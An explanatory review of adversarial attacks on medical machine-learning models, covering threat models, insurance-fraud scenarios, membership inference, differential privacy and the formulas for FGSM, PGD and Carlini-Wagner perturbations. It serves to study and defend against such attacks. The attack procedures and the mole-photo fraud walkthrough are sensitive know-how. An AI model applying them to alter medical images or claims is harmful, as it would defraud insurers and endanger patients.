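# Adversarial attacks on machine-learning models in medicine and biomedical research: threat models and defences

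## What a medical prediction model does and what it means to attack one

A medical prediction model is a computer program that uses a patient's measurements, such as a scan, a heart trace or blood results, to estimate something about the patient, such as the probability of pneumonia. A machine-learning algorithm, rather than a person, works out how to get from the measurements to the estimate by fitting the model to thousands of past cases with known answers. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the model's inputs, training data or parameters to change its output. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, trace early examples to the spam filters of 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such attacks against neural networks, the type of model now used for most automated reading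 of medical images.

An attacker's goal depends on what the model is for. In the translational setting, a hospital or company is validating a model for patient care or already using it, and an attacker usually wants a wrong prediction. In the research setting, the product is a published result, dataset or method, and a dishonest investigator may want predictions that look better than they are.

### How a chest X-ray becomes a score

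A chest X-ray classifier illustrates the main parts of a medical prediction model. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 121-layer neural network that scores frontal chest X-rays for pneumonia and, in an extended version, for 14 diseases. Its training data came from a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. *Predicting intubation support requirement of patients using Chest X-ray* (2020) describes how software prepares each image by shrinking it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescaling the brightness values by a fixed mean and spread. The network therefore receives a list of 50,176 numbers, one brightness value for each pixel.

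The network is a long chain of arithmetic on that list. CheXNet is a convolutional network, so its layers slide small filters over the grid of numbers and pass the results on to the next layer. The filters are made up of millions of numbers, which are the model's parameters. The chain ends in a score between 0 and 1 for each disease. Somebody then has to choose a cutoff above which the software reports "pneumonia", and Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, point out that this choice often depends on business or clinical concerns rather than technical ones.

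Training sets the parameters. For every training image, the algorithm compares the score with the label, the recorded right answer, and computes a loss, a number that grows as the score gets further from the label. *Context Learning for Bone Shadow Exclusion in CheXNet Accuracy Improvement* (2020) reports that CheXNet's loss was binary cross-entropy. For an image that shows the disease, this loss is −ln(p), where p is the score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The algorithm then computes the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats this with more images.

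Anyone who has the trained model can do the same calculation for an image's pixels instead of the model's parameters. With the parameters held fixed, the slope of the loss for each pixel shows which small change in its brightness would make the model's answer worse. Many attacks on medical images rely on this.

### Where someone could interfere

Vassilev and colleagues divide a model's life into a training stage and a deployment stage. For a hospital model, it helps to use more stages, because different people have access to it at different times.

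Building a medical imaging model begins with collecting images from a hospital's picture archive. The labels often come from radiologists' written reports, which language software searches for the names of diseases. Anyone who can write to the archive, the reports or the assembled dataset can add false cases or alter true ones. Kulkarni and colleagues note that radiologists frequently disagree about the same scan and that their reports tend to omit findings irrelevant to the immediate question. A few hundred deliberately false labels in a large collection would therefore be easy to hide among the many honest errors.

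Training also gives attackers other ways to compromise a model. CheXNet started from the parameters of a network that had already learned to sort everyday photographs from the ImageNet collection. This practice is common, and it has grown with foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad data that developers reuse for many tasks. Whoever supplied the starting parameters could have tampered with them. Someone could also have tampered with the code. Vassilev and colleagues list control of the source code as a separate attacker capability, and give the random number generator and third-party libraries as examples. Some hospitals also train a model jointly without pooling their patients' data, by each sending parameter updates to a central server (federated learning). A single dishonest participant can then send harmful updates.

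The developers then validate the finished model by measuring its performance on data they held back from training, called the hold-out set. Kulkarni and colleagues call this internal validation when the hold-out images come from the same sources as the training images, and external validation when they come from a source the developers had not used. Someone who can edit both the training and hold-out images can make the measured performance almost whatever they like. This matters most in research, where one laboratory often controls both sets.

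When the model is in use, a new X-ray travels from the scanner through the archive to the model, and someone could alter it on the way. People who can only submit images and see the scores can also learn about the model and the patients whose data trained it. Training may also resume after deployment. Hospitals change their scanners, procedures and mix of patients, the model's performance drops, and developers retrain it on recent data, which gives anyone who can influence those data another chance to tamper with the model. The real poisoning incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, including campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, all hit systems in other fields that kept training on new data after release.

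An intruder in the hospital network could also cause a wrong result without exploiting the model, by swapping two patients' files or typing over the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the surrounding computer platform to ordinary cybersecurity and reserve the term adversarial machine learning for attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of the model. The boundary is a practical one, and a single attack can involve both kinds, since an intruder may well need to break into the archive before subtly altering a scan.

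### The kinds of attack

Five terms cover most of the literature.

- An evasion attack alters an input at the time of prediction so that a finished model gets it wrong. The altered input is an adversarial example, and usually a person looking at it sees no difference.
- A poisoning attack inserts or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. It may damage the model across the board or only for a few chosen cases.
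- A backdoor is a poisoned model's hidden rule that gives the attacker's output whenever a chosen trigger appears, such as a small white square in the corner of an X-ray. Without the trigger the model works normally, so neither internal nor external validation is likely to reveal it.
- An enhancement attack subtly alters a whole dataset so that models trained and tested on it appear more accurate than they are.
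- A privacy attack extracts information that the model's owner did not mean to release. The commonest example is membership inference, finding out from a model's outputs whether a given person's data were used to train it, which can itself disclose a diagnosis if the training set consisted of patients with one rare disease.

Two of these, membership inference and enhancement, do not fit the general definition of an attack neatly. Membership inference need not alter anything, since the attacker only queries the model and studies its outputs. Enhancement has no entry in the NIST taxonomy, which sorts attacks on prediction models by whether they disrupt the service, distort its predictions or leak confidential information. In all three categories, the attacker is assumed to work against the system's proper purpose. In an enhancement attack, the attacker may be the person who built the model,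 and the victim is whoever believes the published result.

### What the attacker knows

Security researchers also classify attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the model and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, the attacker might know the design but not the parameters, or have data that resemble the training data.

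Vassilev and colleagues defend assuming white-box access, which may seem too generous to the attacker, as a test against the worst case. In medicine, the assumption is also useful because an attacker may be able to build a similar model. CheXNet's general design is published and its training images are public, so an outsider could train a similar model, use white-box access to compute an attack on it, and then use that attack against the original. This is a transfer attack, which is computed on one model and used against another that the attacker cannot inspect. How well such attacks work in practice has to be measured, but because they are possible, keeping a model's parameters secret protects it less than one might suppose.

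*Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost, 2023) places the enhancement attacker beyond the white-box level, because a researcher who owns the dataset can change all the training and test data before anyone else sees it. What an attacker knows and what they can change make up much of a threat model, which also states who the attacker is and what they want.

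### Measuring a model, and measuring an attack

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is often a poor measure of a model's performance. Kulkarni and colleagues give an example with 100 patients, ten of whom are ill. The model finds five of the ten and raises ten false alarms among the healthy. Its accuracy is 85%, although it misses half the sick patients and two out of three of its alarms are false. For this reason, papers tend to report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff, but Kulkarni and colleagues warn that it can still make a model look better than it is when the disease is rare. An attack can push AUROC below 0.5, which means the model tends to rank healthy patients above sick ones.

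To measure an attack, one must first specify how much the attacker may change the input. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial example as the original input plus a perturbation, where the model's answer is wrong and the distance between the two versions is at most ε, the perturbation budget. This budget usually limits the change to each pixel separately (the ℓ∞ norm). On a grey scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 2/255 lets every pixel become up to two steps lighter or darker. Other work limits the total change over the whole image.

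Two figures describe the outcome of an attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended error, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under attack at a stated budget. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 X-rays right, and an attack turns 60 of those 90 into errors. Robust accuracy is 30%. The success rate is 67% if one counts only the images the model originally got right, but papers differ in which images they count. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without its denominator, and meaningless without the budget, since an attacker who may change the whole image will always succeed. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack with the same budget might have caused more errors.

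### Why a good test result says little about the worst case

Accuracy on a hold-out set is an average over images as the hospital produced them, but an attacker needs only one altered version of one image that the model gets wrong. If each of an X-ray's 50,176 pixels can go up one brightness level, go down one level or stay the same, the X-ray has 3 to the power of 50,176 possible versions, a number almost 24,000 digits long. The test set contains only one of them, and the model may get that one right and be wrong on any number of the others.

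Scanners produce random noise all the time, but it almost never turns up the bad versions of an image, and a simplified model shows why. In this model, the score is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, and every pixel changes by one step. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical effect on the score is that of 224 pixels (the square root of 50,176). If every pixel changes in the direction that raises the score, nothing cancels, and the effect is 224 times as large, even though no pixel has changed by more than before. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Dong and colleagues cite the view that they behave enough like one, over short distances, for small coordinated changes to add up in this way.

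So a model's predictions can be stable under random noise and still change under attack, but a model that resists every change within the attacker's budget also resists random noise within that budget. The budget always allows leaving the image unchanged, so any image the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as an error under attack. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed ordinary accuracy on the same images.

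### Accidents that resemble attacks

Noise is the simplest way a prediction can change by accident. A grainy image or a patient who moved during imaging can push the model's score across the cutoff, but nobody chose that disturbance for its effect on the model.

Moving a model to another hospital does more harm. Kulkarni and colleagues describe data set shift, in which the images where the model is used differ from its training images because of differences in scanner make, exposure settings, procedures or patients. The share of patients with the disease can also change, as in an epidemic, and so can the way radiologists interpret a given shadow. Any of these changes can ruin the performance of a model that did well on its hold-out set, even without an attack. The usual check is external validation, which tests the model on images from a second hospital. It catches much of this shift, but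 it measures average performance on ordinary images and does not search for the worst case.

A shortcut is the accident that is hardest to tell apart from an attack. It is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. If one of two hospitals sees far more pneumonia than the other, any trait of the image that identifies the hospital also predicts pneumonia, and Kulkarni and colleagues mention a pneumonia model that relied on such a difference. A shortcut looks much like a backdoor because an irrelevant mark in the image determines the answer in both, but in a backdoor somebody planted the mark on purpose. An attacker who discovers an accidental shortcut can use it as a trigger. Dong and colleagues discuss a theory that connects shortcuts more closely with evasion. According to this theory, adversarial perturbations work by altering patterns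 that do help to predict the label but that people do not perceive.

Vassilev and colleagues place failures without an adversary outside the field. This division is sensible for research, but it doesn't help a radiologist looking at one wrong score, who can seldom tell from the score alone whether an attack or an accident caused it. An attack differs from an accident in that someone chose the change for its effect, and evidence of that choice usually comes from access logs, an untouched copy of the scan or the history of the dataset.

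### Other kinds of medical data

The X-ray example also applies to other kinds of data, although the idea of a small change does not always apply to them. In *SoK*, a systematic survey of security research on healthcare AI, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that 41.1% of the studies concerned image diagnosis and only 2% concerned the prediction of disease risk.

Radiology images (X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound) are two- or three-dimensional grids of brightness values. Pathology slides are microscope images of stained tissue, so large that software generally cuts them into tiles and combines the results. Omics data are large-scale molecular measurements, such as DNA sequence, gene expression or protein levels. They often contain thousands of numbers for each patient, and no clinician can check them by eye. Electrocardiograms (heart traces) record voltage over time, and an altered trace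 must still look like a heartbeat. Patient records mix laboratory values, billing codes and free text. An attacker cannot change a diagnosis code slightly, and any reader may notice a single altered word.

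## Who could attack, with what access, and to what end

The same altered chest X-ray could come from a patient who wants an earlier operation, a doctor who wants to bill for one, or a criminal who has broken into the hospital's archive. Chang and colleagues sort possible attackers of healthcare AI into five groups by motive, knowledge and capability. The capabilities they list are controlling the training data, controlling the model's parameters, controlling the input at prediction time, querying the model, and seeing its explanations, such as a map of the pixels that most influenced a score.

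Patients have the least access. Most measurements go from the hospital's equipment to the model without the patient handling them. In telemedicine, however, patients send in their own photographs and readings. Chang and colleagues suggest that a patient might want a false negative to avoid the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. Such a patient would usually know nothing about the model and might get only one try.

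Clinicians can do more, since they choose the model's inputs and see its outputs. They seldom know its parameters, but they can submit several versions of an image and compare the scores. The obvious motive is money, because a false diagnosis can justify a treatment that the patient does not need. Medical professionals already commit fraud by other means. Chang and colleagues cite charges that the US Justice Department brought in 2024 against 193 people, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners or other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses.

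A company that supplies or hosts a model may know everything about it and control its training data and parameters. Security researchers generally assume that such a company is "honest but curious", meaning that it runs the model faithfully but may try to learn private facts from the data. Chang and colleagues drop this assumption in one experiment, where a dishonest provider helps clinicians make healthy patients look ill for insurance claims. Because the provider could change the model's scores directly, altering the images would help mainly if somebody else could rerun the model and check the scores.

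Insurers and other outside organisations may have the most money at stake, according to Chang and colleagues, but they have little access to a hospital's models and would probably need a partner inside. Criminals break in, often through the picture archive or the old versions of Windows that many hospitals still run. They could then alter scans or poison training data, usually without knowing the model's parameters. Most of them can make money more simply by encrypting the hospital's files and demanding a ransom.

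### The dishonest investigator

All five groups attack a model that somebody else relies on, whereas the investigator behind an enhancement attack usually built the model and controls all its data. The investigator may want a publication, a grant or an investor's money.

Sharing data and code, the usual remedy for doubtful results, gives little protection here. *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (2023) points out that subtle manipulation can produce a false result even when the investigator shares both. A second team that reruns the code on the shared data gets the same result, because the data already contain the alterations.

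Outsiders can corrupt research too. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) considers an AI system that takes a research question, searches the internet for suitable datasets and runs the analysis. The attacker uploads a corrupted version of a real dataset, and the attack works only if the system chooses that version over the alternatives. The scientist using the system is honest, and the attacker has no access to the system or its training data.

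| | Research setting | Translational setting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A false finding, usually a model that looks more accurate than it is | A wrong prediction about a patient, payment of a claim, or disruption of a service |
| Access | An investigator controls the whole dataset and the model; an outsider controls only a public dataset that others may download | Usually a single input or a number of queries, sometimes part of the training data, rarely the parameters |
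| Victim | Readers, funders and other researchers, and later any patients whose care relies on the finding | The patient, the hospital or the insurer |
| Likely means of discovery | Another team collects new data and gets a worse result, or someone compares the published data with the original recordings | A clinician doubts the result, an auditor checks the claim, or staff find an intrusion or compare the file with an untouched copy |

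In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, a 2019 article in *Science*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues note that the US drug regulator had shown interest in letting algorithms measure the outcomes of clinical trials. If it did, a company could add a calculated perturbation to the scans taken after treatment so that the algorithm reports an improvement. The company would control the data much as a dishonest investigator does, and patients would receive the drug as a result.

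### The argument from insurance fraud

Finlayson and colleagues' main argument concerns American health insurance. Insurers process billions of claims a year and increasingly use machine learning to approve them and detect fraud. The doctors and hospitals that write the claims supply the models' inputs and have a financial interest in the outputs. They also have plenty of practice in shaping those inputs.

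Much of this shaping is fraud, which Finlayson and colleagues describe as a $250 billion industry. A common form is upcoding, in which a clinic bills for a more expensive service than the one it provided. Some of it is harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors on its website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse the combination. It recommended billing for the component diseases, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor chose the codes to influence the insurer's decision.

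Finlayson and colleagues expect the same behaviour to spread to images and text as insurers begin to ask for them as evidence. In their example, an insurer pays for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier flags the photograph as suspicious. A clinic that wants payment for removing harmless moles might first send photographs of other patients' melanomas. Once the insurer starts checking, by human audit or software, that each photograph shows the right patient, the clinic could photograph that patient's harmless mole and add a perturbation too small to see that moves the classifier's score above the cutoff. An auditor would then find the correct patient and an ordinary-looking mole. If the mole was a borderline case, dermatologists may disagree about it anyway, which makes it hard to show that the score was wrong.

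Without access to the insurer's model, the clinic would have to use a transfer attack or learn from the insurer's replies to many claims.

An attacker may want to help a patient rather than make money. Some insurers use risk scores to refuse prescriptions for opioid painkillers. A doctor who is sure that a patient needs the drug might deceive the insurer by adding particular phrases or billing codes to the record because they lower the score.

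### Easier ways to cheat

The weakness of the mole scenario is that a clinic that can alter a photograph can usually also replace it, which requires no mathematics. The clinic could take a dozen photographs of the actual mole and send the worst-looking one. It could also bill for an operation that never took place.

Fabricating a medical image has also become easy. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* reports a 2026 study in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by ChatGPT or the image generator RoentGen. Only 41% of the radiologists who did not know the study's purpose noticed unprompted that some images were artificial. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy on average. The study's leader warned that someone could use an invented fracture in a lawsuit. Unlike an invisible perturbation, which deceives only the model,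 an invented fracture can deceive the person reading the X-ray.

Calculating a perturbation is worth the trouble for a clinic only in fairly narrow circumstances. A model has to make the decision with little human review, since a person who looks at the altered photograph still sees a harmless mole. The insurer also has to be good at catching swapped and invented images but miss slightly altered ones. Even then, the clinic needs a way to find a perturbation that works on a model it cannot inspect.

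In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson answered similar objections to an earlier version of the work. He conceded that attacks on imaging systems were not "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image-reading software for approvals. He also accepted that the threat requires people who would send an adversarial image but not a fake one. He thought such people existed, because many doctors would hesitate, for legal and moral reasons, to submit another patient's scan but would feel comfortable rotating an image, rescaling it or choosing the most favourable of several.

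Finlayson counts those milder acts as adversarial attacks because an adversary supplied the input, however they made it. This broad definition makes his argument more plausible but changes what it supports. By this definition, billing staff who try combinations of codes until insurers accept them are already attacking the insurers' models. But a model that resists tiny changes to pixels could still be fooled by a doctor who sends the worst of a dozen unaltered photographs. The record of billing fraud is good evidence that people will game medical models, but much weaker evidence that they will use calculated perturbations to do so.

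Finlayson ranked adversarial attacks well below problems such as data set shift and bias. He thought it unlikely that anyone would use them to injure patients, and compared them with attacks on pacemakers, which had been possible for more than a decade though few people seemed motivated to try them. He advised asking, for each system, whether the people who send in the data want a different result from the people who run the model. A hospital that uses a model on its own patients may well have no such conflict.

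Insurers' use of AI has grown. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, describes a pilot programme in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for Americans over 65. An 83-year-old man with a painful back condition was refused one part of a planned procedure three times. His doctors sent more documentation after the first refusal, and after the third he learned that AI had made the decision. Cases like his give honest doctors a reason to learn what the software accepts, but a refusal is not evidence that anyone has tried to fool it.

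### Whether it has happened

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. In 2026, a short search of news reports and of PubMed, an index of medical papers, also found no documented case of someone maliciously using an adversarial example or poisoned training data against a clinical model. The search was far from exhaustive. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight attack scenarios for health care, and states that they are "not based on documented incidents".

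Fraudulent claims and ransomware are well documented, so the motives and some of the access exist. Chang and colleagues mention malware that stopped Illinois hospitals from submitting claims to Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. But these crimes did not require anyone to exploit a model's learned behaviour.

The lack of known cases is hard to interpret. A successful adversarial attack could easily pass for an ordinary error, but people eventually uncover a good deal of medical fraud, and none of it seems to have involved such attacks. The simplest explanation is that easier methods still work. If so, adversarial attacks may become more attractive as insurers and hospitals get better at blocking those methods.

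### What researchers have studied

Chang and colleagues surveyed 101 papers and report that 43.8% of studies concerned evasion attacks and 8.2% concerned availability attacks, which stop a model from working properly for anyone. These shares, like the 41.1% for image diagnosis and 2% for disease risk, are only a rough guide. Some do not correspond to whole numbers of papers out of 101 (44 papers would be 43.6%), so the team probably counted some papers more than once. Also, 73 of the papers came from general searches of Google Scholar and a preprint server, and the team read only the first ten pages of Google Scholar results.

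Even so, the research does not closely match the likely attackers. The case for expecting fraud is strongest for claims and billing codes, where people already manipulate the inputs. Yet the survey found only one evasion study and one privacy study of software that assigns billing codes, and its list of applications has no category for insurers' claims models. Criminals who attack hospitals mostly disrupt services, but few of the studies concern disruption. The five groups do not include the dishonest investigator.

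Access to data explains part of the mismatch. Chang and colleagues note that most healthcare datasets are private and that ethical concerns make it hard to test attacks on working systems, so researchers use public data. Large collections of chest X-rays are public, but insurers have no reason to publish their fraud detectors. The number of successful attacks on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence of how likely such attacks are in a hospital.

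### Finding out whose data trained a model

In membership inference, the most common privacy attack, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the model's training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) stresses that revealing membership alone does not necessarily harm anyone. It does harm when being in the training group reveals something sensitive about a person, as with a group of cancer patients, an example from *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026).

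The attack works because models tend to be slightly more confident about records they were trained on. An attacker gets the model's prediction for the target record and compares its confidence with that of reference models, which are similar models the attacker has trained or downloaded. If the confidence is closer to that of models trained on the record, the attacker concludes that the person was in the training data.

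Chang and colleagues tested this on a model that reads heart traces. An attacker with 16 reference models and data much like the training set reached an AUROC of 0.66. A more realistic attacker, who did not know the model's design and held only some of its training records, did worse. The best AUROC was 0.58 with 10% of those records and 0.54 with 1%. They concluded that current attacks may not pose a severe privacy risk for such models.

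Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, show why an average of this kind can mislead. They used seven clinical datasets, covering X-rays, mammograms, skin and eye images, heart traces and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that every record was in the training data of about 100 models and absent from the other 100. They could then measure how far each record changed the models' confidence. The confidence p first goes through the logit transformation, ln(p/(1−p)), which makes its distribution roughly normal. The AUROC of the attack on one record is then

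Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models that trained on the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models that did not, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that a typical model gives the right diagnosis a confidence of 0.97 if it trained on the record and 0.90 if it did not. After the transformation these are about 3.5 and 2.2. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUROC is about 0.96, so the attacker would rarely be wrong about this patient.

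Knolle and colleagues took each patient's most exposed record as the measure of that patient's risk. In every dataset they found a small group of highly vulnerable patients, even though the success rate over all records was close to guessing. Larger models exposed more people. On a collection of skin images, the share of patients with an AUROC of at least 0.95 rose from none with the smallest model to about one in ten with the largest. (That collection does not identify patients, so the calculation treats each image as a separate person.)

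Unusual patients were at greater risk. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, records of Medicaid patients were 126% more common than in the full dataset, and those of Black patients were 31% more common. In the mammogram collection, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed images as overall, although the models only estimated breast density.

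The near-perfect figures describe what an attacker could achieve with very good reference models. Knolle and colleagues also tried a simpler attack on two public chest X-ray models, using one downloaded reference model and training none themselves. Over all records, it reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in that test came from different hospitals, so part of the success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images. The OECD's *Medical AI Models Expose Privacy Risks for Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its public AI incident monitor, refers to "actual privacy breaches", but the study consists of experiments by researchers on datasets available for research.

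This memorisation of patient data can also cause harm without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) reports that training on a patient's old records shifts the model's predictions on that patient's later records, even after the patient's health has changed. People who contributed data could therefore face a higher risk of misdiagnosis.

The main countermeasure is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the finished model. During training, the algorithm caps each record's contribution to the parameter updates and adds random noise. For two training sets that differ in one record, the probability of any given training outcome can then differ by at most a factor of e^ε (about 2.7 at ε = 1), apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection. This ε is a privacy budget, unrelated to the perturbation budget. Federated learning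 does not help against membership inference of this kind, because the attacker queries the finished model.

In Knolle and colleagues' experiments, stronger differential privacy reduced the attack's success against all patients. At ε = 1, its success against a few patients still exceeded the theoretical limit, because the guarantee covered single records and some patients had contributed several. A guarantee covering all of a patient's records together would prevent this.

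Differential privacy reduces accuracy, but estimates of how much differ. Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which strong privacy protection reduced performance very little. In *Safeguarding biomedical AI*, a review of 87 studies, Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang (2026) found that differential privacy reduced performance on imbalanced data, and they warn that the added noise most harms the detection of rare events and performance for small subgroups. Both findings can be right, because a loss confined to a small group hardly changes the average. In that case, the patients who most need the protection are also the most likely to get worse predictions because of it. Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools.

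## Small calculated changes that flip an image diagnosis

Nearly all white-box evasion attacks on medical images use the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel to find changes that make the model's answer worse. They differ in how many times they repeat the calculation and in whether they fix the size of the change beforehand or minimise it.

### Raising the loss within a budget

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

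maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's parameters and L is the loss. The perturbation δ is a list of changes, where δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget.

This attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong answer t and minimises L(θ, x + δ, t), which moves the model's output towards t. The two attacks are equivalent for a model that only separates "pneumonia" from "no pneumonia". With many classes, a targeted attack is harder because the model has to assign the image to one particular class.

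Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the pixels change. Practical attacks approximate the solution.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The cheapest approximation treats the loss as if it changed at a constant rate in every direction. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, so that gᵢ is the slope for pixel value i. For small changes to an image with n pixel values,

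L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where the slope is positive, the best permitted change is +ε, and where it is negative, the best is −ε. The steepness of the slope makes no difference, since the attacker cannot transfer unused budget from one pixel to another. This gives the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

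x′ = x + ε · sign(g).

The altered image is x′, and sign(g) replaces every slope with +1, −1 or, if the slope is exactly zero, 0. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that software then clips any value outside the valid range, such as one brighter than white. In the best-known demonstration, a network was 57.7% confident that a photograph showed a panda. After each pixel value was changed by about one brightness step, the network was 99.3% confident that the photograph showed a gibbon.

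If the model is a weighted sum, the approximation is exact for the score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel), each between 0 and 1 in this example. Suppose the model multiplies each value by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, then adds the products and a constant to get a score s. It converts s into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose also that a patient with the disease has a score of 3.89, which corresponds to a probability of 98%.

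The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 2/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the changes push the score down, and together they move it by

150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 11.8.

The score falls to about −7.9 and the probability to 0.04%. If the directions were random, the score would typically shift by only √150,528 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.03, and the probability would stay at roughly 98%. The attacker doesn't need the whole budget, since a calculated change of 0.66/255 per value brings the probability down to 50%.

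Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score moves by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. They also tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99%, but it had to change pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, because the images have only 784 pixels and each one has to contribute more. Bigger images may not always be easier to attack, because a model trained on them may spread the same evidence over more pixels and give each a smaller weight.

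### Many steps: projected gradient descent

In a real network the slopes change as the image changes, so directions computed at the original image may be wrong by the time the attacker has used half the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(g⁽ᵗ⁾) ).

Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the image after t steps, g⁽ᵗ⁾ is the gradient at that image and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any pixel value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value. If ε is two brightness levels, a pixel that started at 100 must stay between 98 and 102, however many steps the attack takes. The search usually starts from a random point within ε of the original image, and the attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

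Mądry and colleagues ran the method from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. For any one image, the final losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and it doesn't rule out rare altered images with much higher loss that a gradient search would miss.

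The extra steps can make attacks on medical images much more effective. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked a skin cancer classifier with a budget of 1/255. One step reduced its accuracy from 88% to 30%, and 20 steps reduced it to 0.4%.

A model may therefore look robust only because the attack was weak. Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, tested a model that detects malaria parasites in images of blood cells. They had compressed it for small devices by storing many of its parameters as 8-bit integers. Its accuracy was 68% under the one-step attack and 0% under 20-step PGD. Their explanation for the 68%, that rounding in the compressed model hid the gradient from the attacker, doesn't fit the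 procedure they describe, which computes the gradients on the uncompressed model. They also seem to have divided the images at random rather than by patient, which may have inflated the model's accuracy of about 98% on unaltered images. The contrast between the two attacks remains despite both problems.

### The smallest change that is enough

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Instead of fixing a budget and doing as much damage as possible, their attack looks for the smallest change that produces the chosen wrong answer:

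minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ.

The first term is the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, so it measures the total change rather than the largest single one. The second term depends on how far the model is from giving the target answer t:

f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, the raw score that the network computes before converting scores into probabilities. The inner maximum is the highest logit among the classes other than the target. Suppose a network gives a mole a logit of 5 for "malignant" and 1 for "benign", and the attacker wants "benign". Then f is 4. It falls to 0 when the two logits are equal, which is its minimum if κ is 0. If κ is 2, f keeps falling until "benign" leads by 2, which in a two-class model means an 88% probability of "benign". A larger κ gives a more confident wrong answer. According to *Adversarial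 Examples* (2018), a larger κ generally requires a larger perturbation, but the altered image is also more likely to work on other models.

The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the best solution leaves the image nearly unchanged, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attacker can try several values and keep the smallest change that works. Carlini and Wagner also write each pixel value of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel values stay between 0 and 1 without clipping.

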